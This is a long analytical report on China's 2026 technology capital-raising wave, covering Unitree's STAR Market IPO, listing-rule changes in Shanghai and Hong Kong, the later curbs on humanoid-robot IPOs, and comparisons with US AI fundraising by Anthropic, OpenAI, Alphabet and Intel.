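Unitree's industry has strong government support. China's 2025 government work report and its plan for 2026 to 2030 both promote embodied AI (AI that controls physical machines such as robots), according to Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026).

Unitree's state investors probably preferred a mainland listing. Leia Wang wrote in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that Unitree quickly raised nearly 1 billion yuan after the industry ministry published guidelines on humanoid robots in November 2023. The investors included Shenzhen Capital Group and the state-backed China Internet Investment Fund, and funds from Beijing and Shanghai joined later. Listing in Shanghai also made it easy to bring in state-owned companies that might buy robots, such as the oil and power groups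 among Unitree's strategic investors.

High valuations were another attraction. In early June 2026, robotics shares traded at about 40 times expected earnings, compared with 14 times for the CSI 300, an index of large mainland companies, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China’s robotics firms line up IPOs to pitch next phase of AI*.

But Unitree got only part of the benefit of those prices because mainland IPOs are priced cautiously. *中國28兆美元資本市場轉向科技業 AI與半導體企業加速籌資* (方, 2026) describes this practice as a limit on what technology companies can raise. If Unitree had sold the same number of shares at Nomura's target price of 370 yuan, it would have raised 15 billion yuan instead of 6.1 billion. Banks in Hong Kong have more freedom to set a high price, although investors there might not have paid that much for a robot maker.

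New York was hardly an option. According to Leia Wang, it became less attractive to Chinese start-ups because Beijing investigated DiDi, a ride-hailing company that had listed there, and because a US law could remove Chinese companies from American exchanges over auditing disputes.

### What China changed to speed up technology listings

The changes came in stages over about a year.

- June 2025: The CSRC and the Shanghai exchange began a trial of confidential pre-review on the STAR Market and created a separate tier there for unprofitable companies. Li (2025), in *China ramps up funding support for AI dragons*, reported the easing together with official support for technology companies' bonds.
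- First half of 2026: ChiNext, a board of the Shenzhen exchange for growing companies, introduced a listing standard for technology companies that do not yet make a profit, according to KPMG.
- 17 June 2026: The Shanghai exchange published rules for unprofitable developers of large language models. It also amended the STAR Market's rules to support other fields, including robotics.
- 22 June 2026: The government said it would support "qualified" foreign-funded companies that want to list on the mainland, as Tang (2026), in *China to back ‘qualified’ foreign firms for listing on domestic markets*, reported.
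- July 2026: Shanghai announced funds for "choke point" technologies and new channels for offshore yuan, and said AI and nuclear fusion start-ups could list before making a profit, according to Nurmamat (2026), in *Shanghai to launch ‘choke point’ tech funds, relax some pre-profit listing rules*.

Pre-review is the change that helped Unitree. It lets a company settle some of the main questions with regulators before formally applying, which shortens the official review. It also keeps sensitive details from competitors for longer, because the company does not publish its application until the formal stage.

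Unitree's 73-day review was therefore only part of the listing process. The company had finished its pre-IPO tutoring, a compulsory period of preparation with a bank, in November 2025, according to The Standard's *Unitree Robotics green channel for A share listing is suspended*. It began trading about nine months later. That was still fast, as approval alone had normally taken a year or more, according to China Money Network's *China’s Tech IPO Market Surges with $32bn Raised in 2026* (2026).

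The Standard covered a report that the authorities had withdrawn Unitree's "green channel", or fast lane, but had not stopped the listing. Unitree did not respond at the time. The exchange still completed its review in record time, so either the report was wrong or losing the fast lane made little difference.

The June 2026 rules came too late to help Unitree. The listing committee approved the company on 1 June, 16 days before the exchange published the rules, although DealStreetAsia's *When will the music stop for China's AI listing boom?* partly credited them for the quick approval. Unitree was also already profitable.

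Those rules matter more to companies that develop AI models. They extend the STAR Market's fifth listing standard, which admits unprofitable companies with important technology (China Daily, *Greater support for emerging tech*, 2026). A model developer needs an expected market value of at least 4 billion yuan (US$593 million), at least one model product in large-scale use, and clear plans for making money from it (Shen, *Shanghai clarifies IPO path for cash-hungry AI labs racing against US*, 2026). ModelBest, which makes AI models that run on phones and other devices, began pre-IPO tutoring in August and could become the first model developer to list this way, according to *ModelBest Begins Pre-IPO Tutoring as On-Device AI Competition Heats Up* (Caixin Global, 2026).

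The STAR Market was largely closed to unprofitable start-ups in 2024 and 2025. China Money Network's summary slightly overstates this by saying that the market shut them out, since the loss-making chip designers Moore Threads and MetaX both listed there in December 2025. The market became much more open in 2026. Its IPOs raised 19.6 billion yuan (US$2.9 billion) in the first half, up from 5.6 billion a year earlier, according to KPMG.

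The easing that the press reported in August 2026 appears to have been this series of changes, not a new rule. A widely repeated Bloomberg report described a broader shift. According to a summary by Thairath Online, China used to support important industries mainly with subsidies, tax breaks and state investment, and now also wants them to raise money from households, which have about US$26 trillion in savings.

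### Was it a response to Anthropic's Mythos?

Little evidence suggests that Mythos, the most advanced model of the US developer Anthropic in mid-2026, caused the changes. The STAR Market began easing its rules in 2025, before Anthropic released Mythos. When the Shanghai exchange published its June 2026 rules, it called large language models a focal point of global technology competition and said their developers urgently needed capital. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI, chip firms are driving an onshore IPO rebound* (2026) gave the motive as technological self-reliance amid rivalry with the United States.

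The competition was partly between stock markets. The Standard's *China to support IPOs by future industry startups, large model companies* reported that the rules came as Wall Street was hosting large IPOs by SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Mythos did worry Chinese financial officials. On 16 June, the day before the exchange published its rules, nearly 100 people from regulators, banks, brokerages and technology companies attended a seminar on the danger the model posed to the financial system, according to Trivium China's *Tsinghua and the regulators huddle over Mythos’ threat to finance* (2026). In August, Semafor's *China’s AI ecosystem gears up to challenge US* (2026) reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was developing a rival to Mythos. The pressure to catch up may have made officials keener to help AI companies raise money, but none of these reports connects Mythos to the listing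 rules.

### What Hong Kong did

Hong Kong opened its own route for technology companies in 2023, under Chapter 18C of its listing rules. Chapter 18C lets companies in fields such as AI, chips and robotics list with little or no revenue if they are valuable enough. In 2024 the exchange temporarily lowered the minimum value to HK$4 billion (US$510 million) for companies with substantial sales and HK$8 billion for those without them. Since May 2025 these companies have also been able to apply confidentially, much as they can in Shanghai's pre-review.

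Companies were slow to use this route, but many now do. According to KPMG, thirteen companies used it in the first half of 2026, up from none a year earlier, and raised HK$29.8 billion (US$3.8 billion). Ng (2026) reported in *Tech pioneers flocking to Hong Kong thanks to revamped listing rules* that these listings had helped Hong Kong overtake New York in IPO fundraising, but it overtook only the New York Stock Exchange. Nasdaq, also in New York, raised more than four times as much as Hong Kong, mostly because of SpaceX.

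Hong Kong's popularity has made listing there slower. More than 340 companies had public applications pending on 19 August, according to DealStreetAsia, which estimated that clearing them would take "well over three years". The backlog would take about two years to clear at the pace of the first half of 2026, when 87 companies listed.

Banks also have too few staff to handle the applications. In January Hong Kong's securities regulator criticised their work on IPOs and said it would consider a senior banker with six or more active applications overstretched. Gordon Crosbie-Walsh of the consultancy ARC Group told DealStreetAsia that banks were putting large AI companies first, and that smaller ones might have to wait until the second half of 2027. Unitree is famous, so banks would probably have given it priority.

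### Could foreign investors buy Unitree?

FinanceAsia asked whether the A-share market can widen its investor base. Unitree's listing does not provide much evidence that it can.

Foreign investors have two main ways to buy A-shares. One is direct trading, which is open to institutions that the CSRC has approved as qualified foreign investors. These institutions have had no investment quota since 2020. They could bid in Unitree's IPO or buy its shares on the market from 19 August.

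The other way is Stock Connect, which lets investors trade mainland shares through brokers in Hong Kong, up to a market-wide daily limit on net purchases. It is simpler for most funds, but it covers only shares on an approved list, and only professional institutions can use it for STAR Market shares. The exchanges normally update the list twice a year, based on companies' size and trading over the previous months. A company that listed in late August would probably have to wait until early 2027 to be added.

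It is unclear how much of Unitree foreign investors own, because reports on the IPO do not say how many shares foreign institutions received. None of the strategic investors was a foreign fund. Apart from any pre-IPO stakes, foreign holdings must be among the roughly 7% of Unitree's shares that can trade. Those shares were worth about 22 billion yuan (US$3.3 billion) on 1 December, less than long-only and sovereign investors reportedly bought from Alibaba in one weekend. Alibaba's foreign shareholders also own a little of Unitree indirectly, because Alibaba invested in Unitree.

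The listing did not obviously bring in many new mainland investors either. CXMT's IPO had drawn almost as many public accounts a few weeks earlier, so the two probably shared many applicants.

Chinese officials do want more foreign money. GMT8 Press' *China Deepens Capital-Market Reforms to Accelerate Tech Listings and Foreign Access* reported that in December 2025 they planned to simplify approval for qualified foreign investors and let them buy more kinds of products. It also noted that foreign holdings of Chinese shares had fallen in 2023 and 2024. Foreign demand may be returning. Inside Telecom's *Beijing Vows to Punish AI Stock Hype* reported that global funds increasingly see mainland AI shares as a cheaper alternative to American ones.

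That argument is weak for Unitree because its price-to-earnings ratio is very high, but it may be stronger for chipmakers. Foreign investors largely missed the rise in STAR Market chip shares, according to China Money Network's *China’s CXMT Launches Near-Record IPO to Boost Semiconductor Self-Sufficiency* (2026), and some may now want to catch up.

### Do faster listings fund industry or pass risk to small investors?

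The case for faster listings is that Chinese AI companies need much more money than they can get privately. Yap (2026) argued in *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models* that these companies' models are only months behind those of US developers, but that the companies have about a tenth of the funding. 方 reported a similar argument from the investor Hong Hao of Lotus Asset Management, who said technology companies have to raise more from the market if they are to rely less on the government.

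Money from an IPO also comes with fewer conditions than most Chinese venture capital. According to Leia Wang, more than 80% of private deals include a redemption clause, which forces the company to buy back an investor's stake, with interest, if it misses a target such as a date for its IPO. In about two thirds of cases the founder is personally liable. A company that needs many years to develop its technology is better off with shareholders who can sell their shares but cannot make the company buy them back.

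The same clauses are also worrying because they push companies to go public before they are ready, which passes the risk to public investors. Leia Wang compares Chinese AI investment to a children's game in which players pass a flower around while a drum beats, and whoever is holding it when the drum stops loses. She thinks the waste can still be worthwhile for the country. About 400 of the 500 electric-car ventures founded between 2015 and 2019 closed, and their shareholders bore the losses, but the survivors became strong exporters.

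Something similar may be happening in Hong Kong. An unnamed venture capitalist told DealStreetAsia that some owners of older technology companies were rebranding them as AI companies so they could finally sell their stakes.

Unitree's listing supports parts of both arguments. The IPO more than covered the cost of the company's projects. But buyers on the first day of trading took on a lot of risk and spent almost four times as much on the shares as Unitree had raised. Their money went to investors who had bought in the IPO, not to Unitree.

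IPO buyers made a large quick profit mainly because the offer price was low, rather than because the review was fast. A slower review would have given investors more time to study Unitree, but it would not have removed that profit. A higher price would have sent more of the public's money to the company, but it would also have made losses more likely for people who won shares in the lottery, which the cautious pricing is meant to prevent.

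The risk will be greater with companies that have no profits. The STAR Market's 500,000-yuan minimum keeps out the poorest investors but does not stop others from overpaying. In early June, the state-run China Securities Journal warned that robot makers' valuations before their IPOs could rise faster than their businesses grew and then fall sharply. Very large IPOs may also push down the prices of other shares. Caixin Global's *China's Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever* (2026) expressed doubt that the A-share market could easily absorb offerings from companies worth 500 to 700 billion yuan.

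Regulators seem to share some of these concerns. At the June forum where he promised more support for AI listings, CSRC chairman Wu Qing also threatened to punish companies and investors that use technology themes to inflate share prices. The Information reported that in September, after Unitree's shares had fallen about 45%, the CSRC informally told some banks and companies that it was raising the bar for IPOs by humanoid robot makers. Reuters said it could not verify that report in *China curbs humanoid IPOs after Unitree's volatile debut, The Information reports*. The Wall Street Journal separately reported a similar signal, according to Outlook Business' *Unitree IPO stokes fear that China's humanoid robot boom is a bubble*.

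Under the reported guidance, a robot maker must show that it can generate recurring revenue and that it is either on course to reduce its losses or achieving real innovation. Unitree was already profitable and might well have met these requirements. Its loss-making rivals could find it harder to list than they expected in June, when the exchange added robotics to the fields it supports.

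## How large was the wave around these two deals?

Fundraising in China had sped up by August 2026, as FinanceAsia wrote, but most of the evidence comes from deals other than Unitree's and Alibaba's. Companies listing in Hong Kong raised almost twice as much per month in July and August as in the first half of the year. In Shanghai, the memory-chip maker CXMT raised more than nine times as much in July as Unitree did in August. The rush ended soon afterwards, and in November Hong Kong IPOs raised only about HK$6 billion (US$0.8 billion), less than a tenth of what Alibaba had raised in one weekend.

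### The main deals of 2026

| 2026 | Company | Main product | Amount | Type and venue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Z.ai (Zhipu) | AI models | under HK$5.4 billion (US$0.69 billion) | IPO, Hong Kong |
| January | MiniMax | AI models | HK$5.5 billion (US$0.70 billion) | IPO, Hong Kong |
| First half | Biren | AI chips | HK$6.4 billion (US$0.82 billion) | IPO, Hong Kong |
| First half | Montage Technology | Memory-related chips | HK$8.1 billion (US$1.03 billion) | IPO, Hong Kong |
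| First half | Victory Giant | Circuit boards | HK$23.1 billion (US$2.95 billion) | IPO, Hong Kong |
| First half | SJ Semiconductor | Chip packaging | 5.0 billion yuan (US$0.74 billion) | IPO, STAR Market |
| June | DeepSeek | AI models | US$7.4 billion | Private round |
| July | CXMT | Memory chips | US$8.6 billion | IPO, STAR Market |
| August | Unitree | Robots | 6.10 billion yuan (US$0.90 billion) | IPO, STAR Market |
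| August | Alibaba | E-commerce, cloud and AI | HK$80.0 billion (US$10.2 billion) | Placing, Hong Kong |
| October | Suzhou Dongshan Precision | Circuit boards | about US$1.4 billion sought | IPO, Hong Kong |
| December (reported) | AgiBot | Humanoid robots | "several billion yuan" | Private round |

The first-half figures come from KPMG. The smallest IPO on its list of the ten largest in Hong Kong raised HK$5.4 billion. Z.ai is not on the list, so it must have raised less than that.

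CXMT's IPO was so large because its business is large. Its revenue rose more than 700% in the first quarter of 2026, to 50.8 billion yuan (US$7.5 billion), according to *China's AI-fueled IPO boom hits $54 billion this year* (Chan, 2026). That quarter's revenue was about 30 times Unitree's sales for all of 2025.

Before its June round, DeepSeek had never taken outside money. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for its first three years himself. Dina (2026), in *China’s AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days*, put the company's valuation in that round at more than US$50 billion. Dina also cited a report by The Information that Liang changed his mind after Anthropic previewed its Mythos model in April, which convinced him that matching it would take far more data and computing power. Mythos therefore seems to have prompted one of the year's largest fundraisings, though it probably did not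 cause China's new listing rules. The investors accepted a five-year lock-up and invested through a partnership that Liang controls, terms that few companies could get from the public.

Kling AI, which develops video-generation models, reportedly raised US$2.8 billion.

The figure for Suzhou Dongshan Precision is an estimate. Yicai Global's *Hong Kong Listing Proceeds to Likely Hit Historic Record This Year* (2026) put its IPO at HK$1.1 billion, but also reported that 20 cornerstone investors, who agree to buy shares before an IPO opens, had taken US$680 million, or about half of the offer. That implies a total of about US$1.4 billion. HK$1.1 billion is almost exactly a tenth of that, so it is probably only the part reserved for the public.

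### The answer depends on what is counted

| What is counted | Total | Unitree's part | Alibaba's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two August deals | US$11.1 billion | 8% | 92% |
| IPOs and secondary listings in Hong Kong and Shanghai, to late August | over US$54 billion | under 2% | Not counted |
| IPOs in Hong Kong, January to August | US$43.7 billion | Not counted | Not counted |
| Share and convertible sales by mainland Chinese companies, to 21 September | US$148.9 billion | 0.6% | about 7%, if included |

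Chan's US$54 billion total, from the data company LSEG, was already higher than the US$46 billion for all of 2025. It may be slightly low. Hong Kong's exchange counted US$43.7 billion of IPOs by the end of August, CXMT and Unitree raised another US$9.5 billion, and the STAR Market's first-half IPOs add US$2.9 billion. Those alone come to US$56 billion. Unitree raised under 2% of either total, and CXMT raised about 16% of LSEG's.

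The Straits Times' *China slows humanoid robot IPO rush as hype outruns reality* (2026) gives the broadest total, which was up 59% on a year earlier. It is the fairest measure of how much Chinese companies were raising from the markets because it includes placings and convertible bonds as well as IPOs. Alibaba's share sale was large even compared with this total, while Unitree's IPO was tiny.

None of these totals measures AI alone. Muyuan Foods, a pig farmer, and Eastroc, a drinks company, had the second and third largest Hong Kong IPOs of the first half. Together they raised HK$23.2 billion (US$3.0 billion), nearly twice as much as Biren and MiniMax combined. The specialist technology companies that listed under Chapter 18C raised 14% of Hong Kong's first-half IPO money, while KPMG's much wider "new economy" group raised 76%. AI's share lies somewhere between the two, depending mostly on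 whether a maker of circuit boards for servers counts as an AI company.

Mainland China's A-share IPOs raised 100.5 billion yuan (US$14.9 billion) in the first half, 87% more than a year earlier, but about 30% of that went to infrastructure and property. Six of the ten largest listings counted as IPOs were property or infrastructure funds.

Leaving out placings can make a market's growth look faster than it is. *HKEX IPO fundraising surges 92% YoY in H1* (闫, 2026) reports that Hong Kong's IPO money rose 92% in the first half, while all the money raised on the exchange rose only 22%, to HK$346.1 billion (US$44.1 billion). By subtraction, money from placings and other share sales by listed companies fell by about 22%, to HK$136 billion. The week of the two deals was exceptional for this kind of fundraising because of Alibaba's placing alone, which equaled 59% of that half-year sum.

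### The pace picked up in summer and then collapsed

Hong Kong's exchange publishes running totals for IPOs. Subtracting each from the next gives the pace during the year.

| 2026 | New listings | Raised in IPOs | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June | 87 | HK$210.2 billion | HK$35.0 billion (US$4.5 billion) |
| July and August | 19 | HK$132.2 billion | HK$66.1 billion (US$8.4 billion) |
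| September and October | 15 | HK$61.5 billion | HK$30.8 billion (US$3.9 billion) |
| November | 9 | HK$6.4 billion | HK$6.4 billion (US$0.8 billion) |

The totals after June come from *Hong Kong's IPO fundraising up 153% in first 8 months* (闫, 2026), *香港财库局陈浩濂：今年首10个月共121只新股在港上市* (中金在线, 2026) and *港交所：11月底证券市场市价总值为41.5万亿港元* (钛媒体, 2026).

The summer peak came from bigger companies. Fewer companies listed each month in July and August than in the first half, but they raised an average of HK$7.0 billion each, up from HK$2.4 billion. Two of them were probably the Apple supplier Luxshare Precision and Zhongji Innolight, which makes optical parts for data centres. Chan counted both among the year's largest Hong Kong deals, but neither is in KPMG's top ten for the first half.

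IPO fundraising on the exchange fell sharply after August 2026. The exchange's year-to-date growth rates imply that companies raised HK$68 billion (US$8.7 billion) from September to November, less than Alibaba alone raised in August and 46% below the total of about HK$125 billion for the same months of 2025. The fall is harder to see in the growth rates themselves because they include the stronger months before September. IPO fundraising was up 153% on the year through August and still up 57% through November.

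Falling share prices are one likely reason. The total value of shares listed in Hong Kong fell by about 12% between the end of August and the end of November, from HK$47.2 trillion to HK$41.5 trillion.

Private funding for robots had already boomed in the first half of 2026, when Chinese developers of embodied AI raised 93.5 billion yuan (US$13.8 billion) in 322 deals, five times as much as a year earlier, according to Yicai's *China's Embodied AI Financing Jumps Five Times to Nearly USD14 Billion*. Unitree's whole IPO raised about as much as these developers did every 12 days on average. The money also spread widely, and 19 more companies reached a valuation of 10 billion yuan (US$1.5 billion) in 2026, joining Unitree, AgiBot and Galbot.

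Gasgoo's *Robot "IPO Wave" Hits the Brakes* (2026) gave a total of 121.7 billion yuan for the robotics sector in the first eight months of the year. If this total and the first-half figure cover roughly the same companies, private investors put in about 14 billion yuan a month in July and August, slightly less than the monthly average of 15.6 billion in the first half. Private investment in robotics therefore does not seem to have sped up in August, although money was still arriving very quickly.

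Yicai listed expected IPOs among the main reasons for the boom, along with better AI models and government support. Private investors eventually need a way to sell their stakes, so delayed listings could also reduce private funding.

### Did robot companies keep listing after Unitree's fall?

Many robot companies were waiting to list in Hong Kong, but counts of them vary. In early June, The Star's *Firms line up IPOs to pitch for next phase of AI* put the number at 46 or more, over a tenth of all applicants. Gasgoo counted 51 in early August. In mid-July, Yicai counted only 16 companies that had filed and ten that had listed in the first half. The larger counts probably include more companies for which robots are only part of the business.

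At least two companies from this group completed their IPOs while Unitree's shares were falling. Mech-Mind, which makes vision systems and software for industrial robots, began trading in Hong Kong on 1 September. Excelland Robotics followed on 9 September and rose 150% on its first day. On 10 September, when Unitree dropped below 500 yuan for the first time, Mech-Mind rose by nearly 10% and another recent listing, SEER Robotics, by as much as 23%. Investors were evidently still willing to buy some robot companies despite Unitree's fall. However, Mech-Mind and Excelland had both started their IPOs well before that fall, so their listings are weak evidence of whether other companies could still start an IPO.

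Makers of humanoid robots had a harder time. On 21 September, Reuters' sources backed up The Information's report that the CSRC was setting stricter standards for humanoid IPOs, according to The Straits Times. One source said these IPOs had effectively stopped for now, while another described a slowdown without a formal ban.

According to those sources, Unitree's share price was the main trigger, but the regulators were also worried about where robot companies get their revenue. Some companies sell to data-collection centres, where the robots are trained, or to joint ventures in which a local government may provide 80 to 90% of the initial investment. Such orders help a company qualify for an IPO and support a high valuation without showing that independent customers want its robots. One source estimated that some companies' valuations could fall by 60 to 70% without the revenue from data-collection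 centres. Mech-Mind's founder, Shao Tianlan, publicly made similar accusations, but his company competes with humanoid makers for investors' attention and he offered no evidence beyond his own posts.

The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid IPOs after Unitree’s volatile debut* (2026) also attributed the curbs to the rush of private funding and the many companies that had filed for IPOs, citing The Information. By that account, regulators would have had grounds to act even if Unitree's shares had held up.

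At least half a dozen humanoid companies were preparing to go public in September, including Deep Robotics, X Square Robot and AgiBot. AgiBot, the best-documented case, started preparing a Hong Kong IPO in July. Gasgoo's *AgiBot Launches Hong Kong IPO Process* (2026) reported that it might list as early as August, but it had still not listed in early December. The new guidance is one possible cause of the delay, because AgiBot has to file with the CSRC even for a Hong Kong IPO. But the queue there was also long, and August may never have been realistic.

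AgiBot's valuation has risen during the wait. In July, investors were reportedly aiming for HK$40 billion to HK$50 billion, or at most about 43 billion yuan. In October, the company planned to raise up to 1.5 billion yuan at a valuation of around 50 billion yuan. By 2 December, it had raised several billion yuan at a valuation of more than 60 billion yuan (US$8.9 billion), according to TechNode's *AgiBot reportedly raises billions of yuan at valuation above $9 billion* (2026).

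Private investors valued AgiBot at close to what Unitree was worth at its offer price, and about a fifth of Unitree's stock market value on 1 December. Yet AgiBot reported revenue of about 2 billion yuan for the first half of 2026, compared with Unitree's 1.15 billion. Relative to first-half revenue, the stock market valued Unitree almost nine times as highly as private investors valued AgiBot. Some of the gap could reflect doubts about AgiBot's revenue or profits, because its figures come from a press report, not a prospectus. But the gap also gives AgiBot's owners a strong reason to want a listing as soon as regulators allow one.

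Leo Wang, a venture capitalist at Qianchuang Capital, said the valuations of some private robot projects had already been cut by 30 to 50%. He also described founders who had attracted dozens of investors within weeks and refused the usual checks on their business. Most likely, investors kept paying more for the best-known companies while the valuations of weaker ones fell.

### Will companies still be able to list?

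The accounting firm EY expected Hong Kong's IPO market to keep its momentum in 2027 because so many companies had applied to list, according to Xinhua's *Hong Kong IPO proceeds set to hit 5-year high in 2026* (2026). The exchange was processing about 610 applications on 20 November, up from just over 500 in late June. EY also found that technology companies had raised HK$213.4 billion in 55 IPOs, more than any other industry.

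A long queue is weak evidence, though, because it shows how many companies want to sell shares but not how many investors want to buy them. It also grows when listings slow down.

A better argument is that investors still compete for the strongest companies. 东方财富网's *今年前10个月，香港IPO融资额超4000亿港元* (2026) reported that shares in leading IPOs were hard to get, and that some mainland companies' Hong Kong shares could trade above their A-shares after listing. That would encourage more mainland companies to list in Hong Kong. Barclays analysts noted that China produced 85% of the world's humanoid robots in 2025, and estimated that humanoids could provide about 3.8% of the country's labour capacity by 2035. If they are right, the industry will need money for years, but investors could still withhold it for long periods before 2035.

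The pessimists had better evidence by the autumn. Yu Fenghui, a consultant at a research centre on Hong Kong-listed companies, told Yicai that eight of the 14 companies listed since September had fallen below their offer price on the first day. Members of the public ordered only 39% of the Suzhou Dongshan Precision shares set aside for them, compared with 8,000-fold demand for Unitree. Institutions were keener and placed large cornerstone orders, but they also had to take a longer view. Jiangsu Slender West Lake, a tourism company, postponed its IPO two days before trading was due to start, partly because of market conditions.

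First-day losses deter applicants who want a quick gain. Shen Meng of Chanson & Co. said in June that people buying robot shares at such high valuations were usually after short-term price rises. By then, an index of humanoid-robot shares had fallen about 13% in 2026, after rising 47% in 2025. Investors in listed robot companies were therefore losing enthusiasm while private investors were investing five times as much as a year earlier.

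Some of the earlier demand may also have been fake. Hong Kong's securities regulator froze more than HK$4.6 billion (US$587 million) belonging to two groups. It suspects them of fraud, including creating false demand for shares, in the IPOs of three companies, none of them a robot company.

Ruiying Zhao of S&P Global Market Intelligence told Chan in August that excitement about AI was driving the boom, but that the boom would last only if companies could show sustained revenue, visible profit margins and realistic valuations. By late September she saw investors moving from "blanket euphoria to selective rationality". The autumn's results fit her description better than they fit either a continuing boom or a complete halt.

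Forecasts for the year have come down. In late October Ronald Wan, chief executive of Partners Capital International, thought Hong Kong IPOs could still raise HK$480 billion to HK$500 billion in 2026, which would beat the record of about HK$450 billion from 2010. After the weak November, reaching that range would take at least HK$70 billion in December. Meeting EY's forecast of just over HK$430 billion would take about HK$20 billion, three times November's total.

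At its average pace in 2026, the exchange would need more than four years to list all 610 applicants. Many will have to raise private money while they wait, as AgiBot did, or give up on listing.

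## How do the sums compare with what US firms raise and spend?

Alibaba's HK$80 billion (US$10.2 billion) was small compared with what US companies raised for AI in 2026. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, raised eight times as much in its November IPO. The four biggest US builders of data centres spend US$10.2 billion on capital expenditure about every five days. But Alibaba spends more than Google's parent, Alphabet, relative to the cash its business brings in. Unitree raised US$0.9 billion, which was far less than any of these sums but a large amount for a robot maker.

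### The two larger share offerings

Intel's share sale was the closer match to Alibaba's. On 11 August, 12 days before Alibaba's placing, Intel (2026) priced 210.5 million new shares at US$95 each to raise US$20 billion, up from the US$15 billion it had first planned. Its share price had almost tripled since the start of the year.

Intel priced its shares 2.6% below the previous close, according to Rooprai in *Intel raises $20 billion from upsized share sale*. Alibaba's discount on the same measure was 3.6%. However, Intel's shares had fallen more than 4% on the day it announced the sale. If the announcement caused that fall, the discount to the earlier price was more than 6%.

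Intel said only that the money was for "general corporate purposes". Rooprai reported that the company wanted to expand its business making chips for other companies. Intel expected capital expenditure of US$20 billion in 2026, so the sale covered about a year of that spending, while Alibaba's placing covered about three months of its own.

Alphabet's offering is harder to compare because the headline figure combines several things. Alphabet priced the deal on 2 June at a total of US$84.75 billion (Alphabet, 2026). The total rose to US$90 billion when the banks used their options to buy more, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings* (2026).

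| Part of Alphabet's offering | Amount | Main stated use |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares sold through banks | US$20.7 billion | General purposes, including AI infrastructure |
| Convertible preferred shares | US$19.3 billion | The same, and options to limit dilution |
| Ordinary shares sold to Berkshire Hathaway | US$10.0 billion | General purposes, including AI infrastructure |
| Shares to be sold gradually at market prices | up to US$40.0 billion | Taxes on staff share awards |

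Alphabet therefore raised about US$50 billion at once, roughly five times as much as Alibaba. It did not plan to start selling the other US$40 billion of shares before the third quarter, and it may never sell them all. Those sales could still help pay for AI indirectly, if they free cash that Alphabet would otherwise have spent on the taxes.

The Next Web's *Alphabet just raised $85 billion for AI* (2026) called Alphabet's deal the largest equity offering in history, ahead of the US$70 billion that the Brazilian oil company Petrobras raised in 2010. Alphabet would have to complete more than half of the gradual sales to pass Petrobras's total.

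Alphabet also pays more on its preferred shares than Alibaba does on its new shares. The preferred shares pay dividends of 6.25% a year, or about US$1.2 billion in total, until they convert into ordinary shares in May 2029. In return, Alphabet will issue a fifth fewer shares if its share price has risen by 25% or more by then. Alibaba gave up 3.57% of the company regardless of how well its shares do later.

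### Anthropic, SpaceX and OpenAI

Anthropic priced its IPO on 18 November at US$83 a share, above the expected range. AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) put the company's value at US$1.5 trillion. The IPO raised US$81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That is about 90 times what Unitree raised, and more than all the IPOs in Hong Kong and Shanghai had raised by late August.

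CBS News called Anthropic's IPO the largest in history, a record that applies only to the initial amount raised. The rocket company SpaceX initially raised US$75 billion in June, but its total reached US$85.7 billion after its banks bought extra shares, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). The AI developers Z.ai and MiniMax had listed ten months before Anthropic, each raising less than a hundredth as much, although Inquisitr repeated the BBC's description of Anthropic as the first purely AI-focused company to offer shares to the public.

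Anthropic's shares opened 34% above the offer price and were up 14% by mid-afternoon, at around US$95. Unitree's rose 460% on their first day. Anthropic's offer price was much closer to the market price, but its sale was so large that a 14% gain gave its IPO investors a paper profit of almost US$12 billion, more than Alibaba raised in its placing.

OpenAI stayed private. In late September, after postponing its IPO, it was seeking at least US$30 billion at a valuation of about US$1.4 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026). In early November, Deutscher (2026) reported a smaller sum at a lower valuation in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. The US$11 billion may be only part of the round.

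The US$11 billion for OpenAI in that report is not far above the US$7.4 billion that DeepSeek raised in June, but it bought investors less than 1% of the company. DeepSeek's investors probably received between a tenth and a seventh of theirs, judging by its reported valuation of just over US$50 billion.

| 2026 | Company | Raised | Compared with Alibaba's placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Alphabet, without the gradual sales | US$50.0 billion | 4.9 times |
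| June | SpaceX | US$85.7 billion | 8.4 times |
| August | Intel | US$20.0 billion | 2.0 times |
| August | Alibaba | US$10.2 billion | – |
| November | OpenAI (reported) | US$11.0 billion | 1.1 times |
| November | Anthropic | US$81.3 billion | 8.0 times |

The five US companies raised about US$248 billion between them. Not all of it is for AI, since SpaceX also builds rockets and Intel makes many kinds of chips.

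### Borrowing

US companies raise even more by selling bonds. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, to sell more than US$305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That would be more than double the 2025 figure and about 8% of all bonds sold by companies with good credit ratings. At that pace, hyperscalers would take 12 days to borrow as much as Alibaba raised in its placing, and less than seven weeks to borrow as much as Alibaba owed in total at the end of June.

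The Bank of England counts Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX as hyperscalers, according to *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026). Their existing debts and future commitments, such as leases and equipment orders, total just over US$4 trillion.

Bonds and share sales pay for much of the capital expenditure, so adding the three together would count some money twice. The Bank for International Settlements' *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) found that hyperscalers were borrowing to fund a growing part of their spending. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI developer that then uses the money to buy the chipmaker's chips. The same dollars can then appear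 in one company's fundraising and another's sales.

The Bank also thinks this investment may be raising interest rates around the world. If so, US spending makes borrowing more expensive for Chinese companies too.

Alibaba's decision to sell shares is not a sign that lenders had turned it away, since Alphabet also sold shares when it could easily have borrowed more. At the end of March, Alphabet had US$46 billion more in cash and investments than in debt, and it has sold bonds in six major currencies. It said it sold shares because it wanted a mix of cash flow, debt and equity.

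### Capital expenditure

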